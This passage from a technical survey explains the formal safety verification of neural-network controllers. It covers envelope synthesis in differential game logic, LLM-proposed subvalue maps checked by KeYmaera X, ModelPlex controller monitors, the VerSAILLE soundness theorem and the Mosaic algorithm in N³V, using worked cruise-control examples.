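*Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) removes this restriction. Its method accepts any game that dGL can express, including games in which the controller chooses a real number, decides how long a motion lasts, or has to reach a goal as well as avoid danger. Kabra and colleagues presented the final version in October 2026 at OOPSLA, a conference on programming languages.

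The envelope now takes the form of a subvalue map, which assigns a formula to every point in the game. The formula describes states from which the controller can still win the rest of the game. For the cruise-control car, the map would look like this:

| Point in the game | Formula |
|---|---|
| start of a cycle, before the choice of a | m > 0 |
| after the choice of a, before the motion | m stays positive for the next T seconds |
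| end of the game | p > 0 |

The controller may make any choice that leads to a state where the next formula is true. Here it may choose any a from −B to B that makes the second formula true. These are the same accelerations that the envelope from the previous section permits.

A map of this kind can still leave the controller stuck. Each formula guarantees that a winning move exists, but the map might forbid that very move. Kabra and colleagues therefore define *inductive* subvalue maps, which have to pass a check at each point:

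- If the controller chooses between two branches, the formula before the choice must imply the formula of at least one branch.
- If the environment chooses, it must imply the formulas of both.
- If the environment decides how often a loop repeats, the loop's formula must imply both the goal and the formula at the start of the loop body, and every round must end with the loop's formula true again.
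- If the controller decides, it must also be able to leave the loop after finitely many rounds using only permitted moves.

A controller that follows an inductive map never loses or gets stuck. All these conditions are dGL formulas, so a prover can check them one at a time.

Kabra and colleagues also prove that a most permissive map always exists. It assigns to each point the statement that the controller can win from there. As with CESAR, this map is exact but impractical, since no algorithm can decide such statements in general. The synthesis algorithm therefore looks for a map made of polynomial equations and inequalities, which a computer can evaluate quickly in any state. It works backwards from the goal. At a loop it has to guess a formula, usually by rewriting the loop as a simpler, loop-free game. It then computes the formulas for the loop body and checks the guess, so a bad guess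 wastes time but does not produce an unsafe envelope.

The algorithm solved five new problems that CESAR could not:

| Problem | What makes it different | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Robot with a target | must reach a goal and avoid danger | 21 s |
| Event-triggered train | the controller decides when to intervene | 23 s |
| Highway driving | the car ahead may brake suddenly | 91 s |
| Surgical robot | the controller chooses any nonnegative damping factor | 168 s |
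| Endless track | safety requires infinitely many changes of direction | 233 s |

The highway problem covers a case that the cruise-control model leaves out. In the event-triggered train game, the controller decides when to interrupt the motion. A carelessly written model would let the controller "win" by interrupting infinitely often, so that time never advances. The train model prevents this by requiring at least one unit of time to pass in each round.

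The rewriting rules that produce the guesses form a library that users can extend, and Kabra and colleagues list the rules that solved these five problems. These successes are therefore weak evidence of how the tool would do on a sixth problem that needs a new rule. On 25 randomly generated problems in which a quadcopter has to reach a safe area without hitting obstacles, the tool solved 17 and ran out of time on the rest, while NYCS, a specialised tool, solved all 25. However, NYCS needs a concrete number for every parameter, whereas a symbolic envelope covers all braking strengths and cycle lengths at once.

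### Letting a language model guess

A language model can replace the library of rules. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5 to propose the difficult formulas in a subvalue map and Z3 or KeYmaera X to check each proposal. If a check fails, the model can try a more detailed proof or return to an earlier guess that may have caused the failure. With a budget of ten dollars per problem, this method produced correct envelopes for four of five new case studies. The 2025 tool solved none of them, although Kabra and colleagues believe it could with the right custom rules.

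The checks ensure that an envelope is safe, but not that it is permissive. In one case study, a forest department must keep the numbers of predators and prey above given minimums forever. It can release more animals, but only at unpredictable intervals. The synthesised envelope requires it to bring both populations exactly to the point where they balance each other. This envelope works and is what the user had asked for, but it would be useless as a specification for a neural network, because a network that released slightly too many animals would fail the check even if both populations stayed well above their minimums.

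### Limits of synthesis

Quantifier elimination is the main obstacle to larger systems. Its running time can grow doubly exponentially with the number of variables, so adding a few can turn a calculation that takes seconds into one that never finishes in practice. The order of the steps also affects the running time. By simplifying formulas early, CESAR solved one benchmark in 26 seconds that otherwise ran for more than 20 minutes without a result. For the 2025 examples, Kabra and colleagues chose problems with interesting control decisions and fairly simple physics to avoid this bottleneck.

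People also still have to supply the sketch, and no synthesis tool can detect that it leaves out the slope of the track. In her 2024 proposal, Kabra made the full freight-train model, which had taken much manual work, the target for automatic synthesis. The train in the 2026 case studies has nonlinear resistance and air brakes whose effect changes over time, and the language-model pipeline synthesised an envelope for it in about 41 minutes.

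## Turning the envelope into a specification for the network

The proof in KeYmaera X covers every controller that chooses only permitted actions, but it does not show whether a particular neural network is such a controller. Teuber and colleagues ask whether the system keeps the same safety guarantee if the network replaces the envelope in the control loop.

VerSAILLE turns the envelope, which is a program, into a formula about the network's inputs and outputs. A soundness theorem then shows that if the envelope is safe and the network satisfies this formula, the whole system is safe.

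### A formula that judges a single decision

A useful check has to test the controller's decision before the car moves. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, reject two simple checks because they come too late. Checking the safety condition is too late because p > 0 only becomes false when the cars touch. Checking the loop invariant is also too late, because once 2Bp > v² is false and the cars are closing in, full braking can no longer prevent the crash.

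ModelPlex therefore derives a controller monitor, ζc, from the envelope. The monitor is a formula that relates the state before a decision to the state after it. Plain variables stand for the old values and variables with a plus sign for the new ones. The cruise-control envelope changes only the acceleration, so its monitor is a formula over p, v and a⁺.

A monitor is correct if the following dL formula is valid, where x stands for all the variables that the controller can change:

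ζc → ⟨ctrl⟩(x = x⁺)

Whenever ζc is true, at least one run of the envelope produces the new values. The formula uses angle brackets because square brackets would require every run to produce those values, which is impossible in any state where the envelope permits two different actions.

The implication is required in only one direction, so a monitor may be stricter than the envelope but never more permissive. The formula "false" is therefore a correct monitor, but it is useless because every network would fail it.

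### Deriving the monitor for cruise control

For the car, ⟨ctrl⟩(a = a⁺) would be a perfect monitor, but it contains a program, and a network verifier can only handle arithmetic. Mitsch and Platzer therefore start a proof of this formula in KeYmaera X, knowing that it cannot succeed because the envelope does not permit every a⁺. The proof rules remove the program piece by piece. The arithmetic that remains unproved is what would have to be true for the proof to succeed, and it becomes the monitor.

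The rules resemble those for square brackets. A choice now becomes an "or", because one successful option is enough, and a test becomes an "and". The command a := ∗ becomes "there is an a such that". Applied to the three options of the envelope, they give:

- **Full braking:** ⟨a := B⟩(a = a⁺) becomes a⁺ = B.
- **Coasting:** the assignment gives a⁺ = 0, and the test adds 2B(p + Tv) > v².
- **Free choice:** there must be an a that passes the tests −B ≤ a ≤ B, E and R and is equal to a⁺. Only a⁺ itself can be this number, so we can replace a by a⁺ in the tests and drop "there is".

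The complete monitor is

ζc: a⁺ = B ∨ (a⁺ = 0 ∧ 2B(p + Tv) > v²) ∨ (−B ≤ a⁺ ≤ B ∧ E⁺ ∧ R⁺)

where E⁺ and R⁺ are the conditions E and R with a⁺ in place of a.

Every step in this derivation replaced a formula with an equivalent one, so the monitor permits exactly the same actions as the envelope. The monitor contains no differential equation because the envelope's tests already predict the state at the end of the cycle. The proof in KeYmaera X justifies relying on these predictions.

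KeYmaera X can derive such monitors automatically and prove them correct. An earlier version of ModelPlex split the proof into branches and produced large monitors with redundant parts. External tools then simplified the monitors, which then needed a new proof. The 2016 version rewrites the formula in place, which gives smaller monitors and avoids the extra proof.

Mitsch and Platzer's theorem about controller monitors also requires the evolution domain of the motion to be true after the decision. The definition used for VerSAILLE omits this requirement. Suppose an engineer had written a ≤ 50 into the domain of the car's motion. Without this requirement, a network that brakes at 80 could pass the monitor, but the model would contain no motion after this decision and therefore no crash, whatever the real car does. The omission is harmless in the actual cruise-control model because the domain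 is c ≤ T and the clock c is zero when the motion begins.

### The question for the network verifier

The network only has to satisfy the monitor in states where the loop invariant, here written ζs, is true. If g is the function that the network computes, the specification is

ζs → ζc, with a⁺ = g(p, v)

Network verifiers search for violations, so the engineer gives them the opposite:

ζs ∧ ¬ζc

A solution is a state inside the invariant in which the network chooses an action that the envelope does not permit. If the verifier reports that there is no solution (usually as "unsat", for unsatisfiable), the network meets the specification in every state inside the invariant. Checking every state is much harder than the task for which Mitsch and Platzer designed the monitor, where a computer only has to insert the current numbers into ζc during a trip and evaluate it.

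Restricting the specification to the invariant also avoids unnecessary requirements on the network. At p = 13 and v = −60, the margin is 2600 − 3600 = −1000, and a crash is unavoidable. Full braking has no test, so the monitor still permits it there, but it permits nothing else. Without ζs in the query, the network would have to output exactly 100 in every state like this, even though a trip that starts inside the invariant and follows the envelope never reaches one.

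For the car, the query contains squares, a product of a⁺ and p, and several alternatives joined by "or", so Mosaic is used to solve it.

### One state worked out

For B = 100 and T = 0.1, the state p = 5, v = −25 has a margin of 2 · 100 · 5 − 25² = 1000 − 625 = 375, so it satisfies the invariant. The next table shows the result of one full cycle for several choices of a.

| Acceleration a | Distance | Relative velocity | Distance needed to stop | Margin |
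|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | −25 | 3.125 | −125 |
| 20 | 2.6 | −23 | 2.645 | −9 |
| 25 | 2.625 | −22.5 | 2.531 | 18.75 |
| 100 | 3 | −15 | 1.125 | 375 |

If the car coasts, it is 2.5 from the front car at the next decision but needs 3.125 to stop. Even with full braking from then on, it hits the front car about 0.14 seconds later, at a relative speed of about 11. Braking at 20 is slightly too weak.

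To find the exact limit, we can write the margin at the end of the cycle as a function of a:

−125 + 6a − 0.01a²

This is positive for a between 300 − √77500 ≈ 21.6 and about 578, and the brakes limit a to 100. Condition R doesn't restrict a further in this state, because the car keeps closing in for the whole cycle even at a = 100. So the envelope permits every acceleration above about 21.6, up to and including 100. A network that outputs 21 here, for example, violates the specification.

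The larger cruise-control network that Teuber and colleagues trained made a wrong decision in this part of the state space, around p = 5 and v = −25, and the car crashed in the simulation.

### A program that behaves like the network

The verifier's result is a fact about a function that turns numbers into numbers. The safety claim is a dL formula about a hybrid program, and dL has no command for evaluating a neural network. Before anyone can prove that the network is safe in the loop, they need a hybrid program that behaves exactly like the network. Teuber and colleagues call it the network's nondeterministic mirror. For the car it is

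mirror: a⁺ := ∗; ?κ; a := a⁺

Here κ is a formula that is true exactly when a⁺ is the network's output for the current p and v. The program chooses a value for a⁺ nondeterministically, discards the run if κ is false, and otherwise assigns a⁺ to a. The mirror's behaviour is still deterministic, because only one value of a⁺ satisfies κ for a given p and v.

For the single-unit controller a = max(0, −2v − p), κ is a short formula with two cases:

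(−2v − p ≥ 0 ∧ a⁺ = −2v − p) ∨ (−2v − p < 0 ∧ a⁺ = 0)

For a larger network, the formula has an extra variable for each unit's output and a case distinction like this one for each unit. Existential quantifiers bind the extra variables, so only the network's inputs and outputs are free. The smaller cruise-control network has two layers of 64 units, so its formula needs 128 case distinctions. That is manageable to write down, even though they allow up to 2^128 combinations.

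κ must have a solution for every input. If it had none in some state, the test would discard every run from there and the safety claim would hold for the wrong reason, as it did for the envelope that could only coast. Since a network always produces an output, this cannot happen here.

One could also write a ReLU network as a long hybrid program of assignments and tests. Guessing the network's output and then testing it instead keeps the whole network in a single formula, κ. This formula connects the two halves of the proof because it is the test in the mirror inside dL and also describes the input-output relation that the verifier analyzes outside dL. Users don't have to load the mirror into KeYmaera X or prove anything about it by hand, since the theorem only requires that it exists.

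### The soundness theorem

The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The safety claim init → [(ctrl; plant)∗] safe is valid, where plant is the physical part of the cycle.
- ζs is a loop invariant for this claim, and ζc is a correct monitor for ctrl. Both are formulas of polynomial arithmetic.
- The network's inputs and outputs correspond to the variables that the envelope reads and changes.
- A sound verifier has reported that ζs ∧ ¬ζc has no solution on the network.

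The conclusion is that the same claim is valid with the mirror in place of the envelope:

init → [(mirror; plant)∗] safe

A verifier is sound if it never overlooks a solution. It is complete if it always detects when there is no solution, but the theorem does not require this. A sound but incomplete verifier may fail to certify a safe network, though it cannot certify an unsafe one.

The proof is by induction over the control cycles. The invariant is true at the start of the trip because init implies it. Suppose it is true at the start of some cycle. The mirror sets a to the network's output a⁺. Since the query has no solution, ζc is true for this state and output. By the correctness condition for monitors, the envelope then has a run that sets a to the same value. The car's motion depends only on the state and on a, so it is the same as it would be after that run. Every cycle of the envelope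 preserves the invariant, so the invariant is true again at the end of this cycle. It therefore holds after any number of cycles, and it implies safety.

The single-unit controller shows how the induction can fail. At p = 5 and v = −25 it outputs 45, which the envelope permits. One cycle later the distance is 2.725, the relative velocity is −20.5 and the margin is about 125, so the invariant still holds. But the controller then outputs only 38.3, while the envelope requires more than 63.9. After the second cycle the cars are 0.87 apart, and stopping requires a distance of 1.39. A permitted action in one state therefore doesn't ensure safety for the whole trip, because the induction step needs a permitted action in every state that satisfies the invariant.

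Teuber and colleagues prove a slightly more general version, in which ζs can be any formula that is true in every state the envelope can reach, even if it isn't a loop invariant. Such a formula might be true in some unreachable state and false one cycle later, so the induction also has to show that the envelope could have produced the whole sequence of states so far.

### Refinement

The induction works because the network refines the envelope. Program A refines program B if B can also cause every change of state that A can cause. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) applies the same idea to conventional controllers. It refines envelopes for Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a safety model for self-driving cars, into deterministic controllers that inherit the proof. For a neural network, the verifier establishes the refinement, and only for states inside the invariant.

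Refinement preserves claims about all runs, because every run of the refined system is also a run of the original. It does not preserve claims that some run reaches a goal, since the network may never produce that run. For example, the cruise-control envelope allows runs in which the car stays close behind the car in front, but a network that always brakes at full strength produces none of them.

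Mitsch and Platzer had ruled out a refinement proof because they wanted to show that a real physical system fits its model, and nobody knows exactly what a real system does. A trained network's weights are known, so a proof in advance is possible for the network. Both of VerSAILLE's proofs still rely on a model of the physical part.

In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) raise the same question of what a safe dL model implies for a concrete neural controller, in their case for highway driving. They also ask whether to treat the network as a black box or a white box. VerSAILLE needs a white box because the verifier works with the weights. If only the outputs are available, one can still use the monitor at runtime.

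### Which networks the theorem covers

The theorem applies to feed-forward networks, which pass their inputs through a fixed series of layers. The activation function is the important feature, and in a ReLU network it is max(0, x).

Teuber and colleagues allow any activation function whose pieces are all Noetherian functions. These are smooth functions built from a chain of functions whose derivatives are polynomials in the variables and the members of the chain. The sigmoid function σ is one, because its derivative is σ(1 − σ). Each of the following classes contains the ones below it.

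| Activation functions | Examples | Theorem applies | Query is decidable | Mosaic applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piecewise Noetherian | sigmoid, tanh, GELU, softmax | yes | not shown | no |
| Piecewise polynomial | x² | yes | yes | no |
| Piecewise linear | leaky ReLU, max pooling | yes | yes | yes |
| ReLU | max(0, x) | yes | yes | yes, with a finished tool |

The query is decidable for piecewise polynomial networks because κ, like ζs and ζc, then contains only polynomials. The query is therefore a formula of real arithmetic, which quantifier elimination can decide. With a sigmoid, κ contains an exponential function, so this argument no longer works. A sound verifier might still succeed for a particular sigmoid network, in which case the theorem applies. Even when the query is decidable, giving an entire network to a general-purpose arithmetic solver is far too slow in practice.

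Some functions outside the convenient classes cause no trouble. A network that selects one of several pieces of advice often ends with softmax, which turns scores into probabilities without changing their order. If the system always follows the advice with the highest probability, the verifier can ignore softmax and work out which score is highest.

### Limits on the network's inputs

The invariant 2Bp > v² includes arbitrarily large distances, but nobody trains a network on arbitrarily large distances. A network might behave well up to p = 100 and absurdly at p = 10,000, and the query would then have solutions that say nothing about normal driving. This is the reason for the range test that Teuber and colleagues add after the motion. If R is the formula that puts every variable within its range, the claim becomes

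init ∧ R → [(ctrl; plant; ?R)∗] safe

The old proof and invariant still apply. R is also an invariant of the new loop, since it is true at the start and the test rules out every cycle that fails it. The engineer can therefore add R to ζs, so the verifier only has to search for violations within the ranges.

In return, the guarantee ends when a trip leaves the ranges. For the car, only the distance limit of 100 matters. Within the invariant, v² is less than 200p, so at distances up to 100 the relative speed is always below 141.4 and cannot reach its limit of 200. But at p = 99 and v = 20, even the strongest acceleration towards the front car leaves it 100.5 behind after one cycle. The model discards this run, so the guarantee doesn't cover what the real car does next.

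Something else must therefore keep the system within the ranges or handle states outside them. An engineer could extend the envelope so that p = 100 counts as a second obstacle. While the cars are moving apart, the remaining distance 100 − p would then have to exceed v²/(2B). The extended envelope would need a new proof, and the network would have to meet a stricter specification.

A separate controller could also take over when the distance exceeds 100, but it must hand back control only in a state that satisfies the invariant. If the car returns to p = 100 with a closing speed of 150, it needs a distance of 112.5 to stop, and the network cannot prevent a crash. At a closing speed of 140 it needs only 98, so the state satisfies the invariant. The guarantee then applies again from this state, because the cruise-control claim uses the invariant as its initial condition.

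### Limits on the network's output

The output range needs the same care, because a safe network must use its upper end. As the margin approaches zero, the permitted range shrinks towards full braking. At p = 2.001 and v = −20, the margin is 0.2 and the envelope permits only accelerations above 99.93. A network can hardly stay within such a narrow range all along the edge of the invariant unless something caps its output at 100.

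The specification that Teuber and colleagues print for the car assumes −100 ≤ a⁺ ≤ 100, so an output outside this range never counts as a violation. Suppose the car's electronics replace such an output with the nearest value in the range. The single-unit controller outputs 130 at p = 50 and v = −90, which becomes full braking and is safe. But if another network outputs −130 at p = 5 and v = −25, the car accelerates towards the front car at full strength. After one cycle the margin is −825, although the verifier reported no problem.

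The safe approach is to make the cut-off part of the network before checking it. This requires only two more ReLU units:

−100 + max(0, a + 100) − max(0, a − 100)

The result equals a when a is between −100 and 100, and otherwise equals the nearest limit. Every output is then within the assumed range, and the verifier checks the acceleration the car will actually use.

### Reusing the specification after retraining

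Neither ζs nor ζc depends on the network's weights, so both stay the same when an engineer retrains the network or adds layers. Teuber and colleagues used the same formulas for three cruise-control networks, one of which was a retrained version of another.

Some changes to the car need no new proof either. B and T are symbols in the safety claim, so if the brakes turn out to be weaker, the engineer puts the new value of B into both formulas and checks the network again. The result can change even if the weights are the same, because a car with weaker brakes has to start braking earlier.

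A change to the equations of motion, such as allowing the front car to brake, requires a new proof. A new proof is also necessary if the network uses additional traffic information that the model has no variable for. The network in the example reads only p and v, so the model's few variables are enough.

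## Checking the network against a nonlinear specification

Standard network verifiers can't process the cruise-control query, ζs ∧ ¬ζc, directly. They accept only linear constraints, but the query contains polynomials such as v² and (v + a⁺T)². It also nests "and", "or" and "not" in ways that the verifiers' input format doesn't allow.

The format is VNN-LIB, which the annual competition for network verifiers uses. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, explain that a specification in this format defines what counts as a counterexample. It contains conditions on the inputs and conditions on the outputs. Each is a list of alternatives, and each alternative is a set of inequalities that must all hold. A query about the car in this form might be

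4 ≤ p ≤ 6 ∧ −26 ≤ v ≤ −24 ∧ (a⁺ < 20 ∨ a⁺ > 100)

If the verifier returns "unsat", the network's output is between 20 and 100 for every state in this box. Even a linear condition that compares an output with an input needs a workaround. For a competition benchmark about a taxiing aircraft, for example, the developers had to add a connection that copies the network's inputs to its output layer.

Teuber and colleagues developed the Mosaic algorithm for this problem. It replaces the nonlinear query with multiple linear ones, which an existing verifier solves. An SMT solver checks the results against the original polynomials. Their tool N³V implements Mosaic for ReLU networks, using the verifier nnenum, the SMT solver Z3 and the SAT solver PicoSAT, which handles only true-or-false variables.

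### Adding linear bounds to the query

Mosaic first finds linear conditions that approximate each polynomial one. Teuber and colleagues illustrate this with the condition p ≥ v²/(2B), which requires the distance to be at least the braking distance. Let s = −v be the speed at which the car closes in. With B = 100, the condition is p ≥ s²/200. For closing speeds from 0 to 100, a stricter condition without squares is

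- p ≥ 12.5 if s is at most 50
- p ≥ 50 if s is above 50

The car needs a distance of 12.5 to stop from a speed of 50 and a distance of 50 to stop from a speed of 100, so every state that satisfies this staircase also satisfies the exact condition. Some states satisfy the exact condition but not the staircase. At p = 5 and s = 25, for example, the car needs only 3.125 to stop, but the staircase requires 12.5.

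Mosaic also uses bounds that every state satisfying the exact condition must meet. For example, the line p = s/2 − 12.5 touches the curve p = s²/200 at s = 50 and lies below it everywhere else, so a state with p < s/2 − 12.5 can't satisfy the exact condition.

N³V computes both kinds of bound with OVERT, an existing algorithm that encloses a nonlinear function between two piecewise-linear ones. These piecewise-linear functions may contain the maximum of two linear functions, which is not linear. If the two linear functions depend on only one variable, N³V splits that variable's range where they cross. Otherwise it replaces the maximum with a linear function that is at least as large as both. For example, for x and y between 0 and 1, it would replace max(x, y) with (x + y + 1)/2. This bound is valid but loose, since at x = y = 0 it gives 0.5 and the true value is 0.

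Mosaic keeps the polynomials in the query and adds the linear bounds as implications, such as "if the staircase condition holds, then p ≥ s²/200". These implications are true for all values in the range, so the new query has the same solutions as the old one.

This part of the check requires bounded ranges for all variables. Without a top speed, the staircase would need infinitely many steps, because a car could always go faster than the last step covers. The limits on p, v and a from the network's training data therefore also make the linear bounds possible.

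### Dividing the input space into tiles

SMT solvers usually handle nested formulas with a method called DPLL(T), which treats each inequality as a true-or-false variable. A SAT solver looks for an assignment of these variables that makes the whole formula true, and a second solver checks whether any numbers fit that assignment. If none do, the SAT solver looks for another assignment.

DPLL(T) repeats a lot of work when the second solver is a network verifier. A verifier like nnenum spends most of its time computing which outputs the network can produce for a given set of inputs, and little time comparing those outputs with a forbidden set. Teuber and colleagues give an example with three input regions and seven forbidden combinations of inputs and outputs. DPLL(T) would run the verifier seven times, recomputing the same outputs.

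Mosaic needs only three runs in this example. It first sets each linear inequality that contains only inputs to true or false. Each combination of settings defines a tile of the input space, called an *azulejo* after the Portuguese wall tiles. Tiles never overlap, because any two differ on at least one inequality. For each tile, Mosaic then joins all the forbidden output conditions with "or", which gives one query in the standard form.

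The staircase alone would divide the closing speeds from 0 to 100 into four tiles:

| Closing speed s | Distance p | Is p ≥ s²/200? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 50 | 12.5 or more | always |
| above 50, up to 100 | 50 or more | always |
| 0 to 50 | below 12.5 | in some states |
| above 50, up to 100 | below 50 | in some states |

The exact condition requires no further work in the first two tiles. In the other two, the linear query omits it, so nnenum also searches states where the braking distance exceeds the gap. These states make up slightly more than half of the area below the staircase. Adding tangents to the curve at speeds 0, 50 and 100 would exclude about 94 percent of them.

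Mosaic uses the same bounds for all tiles. If it approximated the polynomial separately for "condition true" and "condition false", both cases would have to include the strip where the linear bounds don't determine whether the condition holds, and nnenum would search that strip twice. The number of repeated searches could grow exponentially with the number of polynomials.

While it builds the tiles, N³V also uses Z3 to discard combinations that no real numbers can satisfy. Teuber and colleagues report these counts for the coarsest OVERT bounds:

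| | Cruise control | One aircraft network |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations that the and/or structure allows | 2,400 | 39 trillion |
| Feasible combinations, one query each | 86 | 66,700 |
| Queries with Mosaic | 20 | 19,000 |
| Feasibility checks | 261 | 78,500 |

The 39 trillion combinations are an upper limit for a tool that first expands the whole formula. DNNV, an earlier tool that rewrites queries by simple expansion, might produce fewer, depending on its rewriting rules. Most of the reduction comes from discarding impossible combinations early. Grouping the remaining combinations by tile gives a further reduction by a factor of 3.5 for this aircraft network and 4.3 for cruise control.

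### Finding the regions where the network is linear

For each tile, nnenum computes the possible outputs exactly. A tile is a polytope, a shape with flat sides. Multiplying by a layer's weights and adding its constants turns one polytope into another. At each ReLU unit, nnenum cuts the current polytope in two where the unit's input is zero, but only if that input takes both positive and negative values within the polytope.

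On each final piece, every unit is either always active or always cut off, so the max functions disappear and the network is a single linear map. If any output from a piece meets a forbidden linear condition, that piece is a counterexample region. A verifier would normally stop at the first such region, but N³V makes nnenum list them all.

The single-unit controller a = max(0, −2v − p) requires only one cut. In terms of the closing speed s = −v, it is a = max(0, 2s − p). In the tile where s is at most 50 and p is below 12.5, nnenum cuts along the line p = 2s. The output is 0 where p ≥ 2s and 2s − p elsewhere.

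### Checking the exact polynomials

Consider the piece where a = 2s − p. One control cycle of T = 0.1 later, the distance is 0.995p − 0.09s and the closing speed is 0.8s + 0.1p. If the staircase is the only bound on the braking distance, an action counts as acceptable only if it leaves a distance of at least 12.5. No state in this tile achieves that, because p is already below 12.5 and the cars are getting closer. So nnenum reports the entire piece, including these two false alarms:

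- At p = 5 and s = 40, the car needs a distance of 8 to stop. The state is outside the invariant, so the specification does not apply.
- At p = 5 and s = 25, the controller brakes at 45, which the envelope permits.

N³V then gives the exact conditions to Z3. Because a = 2s − p on the whole piece, N³V can replace a⁺ with this expression. The remaining question is whether the piece contains values of p and s with

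200p > s² and 199p − 18s ≤ (0.8s + 0.1p)²

The first inequality places the state inside the invariant. The second means the car can no longer stop in time after the cycle. The state with s = 40 fails the first inequality, and the state with s = 25 fails the second. But from there the car reaches p = 2.725 and s = 20.5 one cycle later, and that state satisfies both. N³V therefore keeps the piece, since it contains a real violation.

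Larger networks have smaller pieces, and many of these pieces contain only false alarms. Suppose a network used the map a = 2s − p only for distances from 4.9 to 5.1 and closing speeds from 24.5 to 25.5. No state in this piece satisfies both inequalities, so N³V would discard the piece.

Each Z3 query has at most as many variables as the network has inputs. For the car, that limit is two, whether the network has one unit or 256. The size of the network affects only how many pieces Z3 has to check.

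Teuber and colleagues measured how the quality of the linear bounds affects running time for three cruise-control networks, one with 128 units and two with 256. A higher N makes OVERT's bounds finer. The last column counts the regions that Z3 rejected as false alarms for the 256-unit network before retraining.

| Linear bounds | Smaller network | Larger network | Larger network, retrained | False alarms |
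|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 65 s | 228 s | 277 s | 5,658 |
| N = 1 | 47 s | 87 s | 124 s | 1,889 |
| N = 2 | 53 s | 300 s | 70 s | 5,604 |
| N = 3 | 92 s | 139 s | 102 s | 1,306 |

Checking all three networks was faster with coarse bounds than with none, but finer bounds didn't always help. With N = 2, checking the larger network produced almost as many false alarms as checking it without bounds. Teuber and colleagues suspect that finer bounds create more queries, and that replacing each maximum with a single linear function sometimes makes the bounds worse. They left a closer analysis for later work.

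### Guarantee and worst-case cost

Teuber and colleagues prove that Mosaic is sound and complete for piecewise-linear networks and polynomial specifications when all inputs and outputs have bounded ranges. It returns "unsafe" if and only if some input and the network's output for it, both within these ranges, satisfy the query.

Mosaic can't miss a violation because the added bounds don't change the query's solutions, the tiles cover them all, and nnenum lists every region that might contain one. Its final answer contains no false alarms because Z3 checks the exact polynomials on each region. Each of these checks terminates because real arithmetic is decidable.

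The exact check was necessary for one of the aircraft networks that N³V proved safe. Linear bounds alone would have left some false alarms, and the proof would have failed.

A check that would eventually finish can still take too long in practice. When Teuber and colleagues analyzed a network that steers a zeppelin through gusts, they gave Z3 only four seconds per region. In 4.1 hours, N³V listed all regions that might contain a violation and confirmed violations in 72 regions. With such a time limit, the method is still sound as long as undecided regions count as potentially unsafe, but it is no longer complete. The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic and a bug-free verifier.

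The worst-case running time depends on the number of inequalities in the query (M), ReLU units (N) and network inputs (I). It grows in proportion to

2^(M + N + 2^I)

M and N appear because there can be 2^M queries and nnenum may find up to 2^N regions for each. The algorithm for exact real arithmetic is doubly exponential in the number of variables, and I is the only number that affects this part. If the solver received the whole network as one formula, every unit would add a variable, and the cost would be

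2^(M + 2^(N + I))

For the car's larger network, N is 256 and I is 2. Leaving M aside, the first expression is 2^260, which has 79 digits. The second is 2^(2^258), and its number of digits is itself a 78-digit number. Neither calculation could ever finish, so the formulas are of little use for estimating actual running times. N³V needs only minutes because most units don't change between active and cut off within a tile, which leaves far fewer than 2^256 regions.

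### Comparison with general-purpose solvers

Teuber and colleagues also tried giving the whole problem to solvers that accept polynomials directly. They encoded both the original, unsafe version of the larger cruise-control network and the retrained version as formulas. For the retrained network, they excluded a small range of very short distances, which they left to a separate emergency-braking controller.

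| Solver | Original network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematica | out of memory | out of memory |
| dReal, cvc5, MathSAT | no result in 12 hours | no result in 12 hours |
| Z3 | "unknown" after 510 s | "unknown" after 1,793 s |
| Z3++ | "unknown" after 2,550 s | "unknown" after 2,269 s |
| N³V | violations found in 87 s | no violation, proved in 124 s |

Z3++ and cvc5 took the top two places for this kind of arithmetic in a 2023 solver competition. Z3 fails on the complete problem, but N³V uses it successfully on the individual regions, so the improvement comes from dividing the problem.

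Another research group had verified a simplified aircraft controller by approximating the nonlinear specification with boxes. Teuber and colleagues applied this technique to the original cruise-control network, again with Z3, but got no result after 50 hours.

Each experiment ran only once, on a laptop processor, so small differences in running time, such as 47 versus 53 seconds, are unreliable. This matters less for the comparison between solvers, where N³V finished within about two minutes and none of the others produced an answer.

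### Properties of the whole input space

Most reports of much larger verified networks, with millions of weights, concern local robustness. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that researchers have studied this property most. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines it for image classifiers as assigning the same label to an image and to every slightly altered copy of it.

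The safety of a controller depends on the entire input space. If p and v each vary by up to 0.1 around p = 50 and v = −60, the expression −2v − p in the single-unit controller stays between 69.7 and 70.3. The unit is active throughout this box, so the controller is linear there. But the box covers only a millionth of the car's input space. Over the full ranges of p and v, −2v − p goes from −500 to 400, so the verifier has to consider both the active and inactive cases.

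In a large network, a small change to one image leaves most units on the same side of zero, so a verifier can treat them as linear. But over the whole input space, nearly every useful unit is active for some inputs and outputs zero for others, since a unit that never switches between the two could be replaced by a linear function.

Teuber and colleagues wrote in 2024 that local robustness verifiers sometimes handle hundreds of thousands of ReLU units, while work on global properties outside control applications had reached about 100. Their own largest networks, for aircraft, have 270. Comparing unit counts is not a fair way to compare progress on these two problems. Controllers have the advantage of few inputs. The cruise-control network has two, whereas the largest image classifier in the 2025 competition has about 150,000.

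### Current network verifiers

α,β-CROWN placed first among the seven tools ranked in VNN-COMP 2025, followed by NeuralSAT and PyRAT. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools are converging on a combination of linear bound propagation and branch and bound, run on graphics processors.

Bound propagation computes a lower and an upper linear bound for each unit instead of splitting the inputs immediately. For example, if a unit's input z lies between −10 and 30, max(0, z) is at least 0 and at most 0.75(z + 10). The verifier combines such bounds into limits on the network's output and stops if these limits prove the property. Otherwise it branches by selecting a ReLU unit and considering the active and inactive cases separately, as *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes. The bounds for that unit are then exact in each case, which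 tightens the limits on the output. This method often settles a query with far fewer cases than nnenum's exact enumeration.

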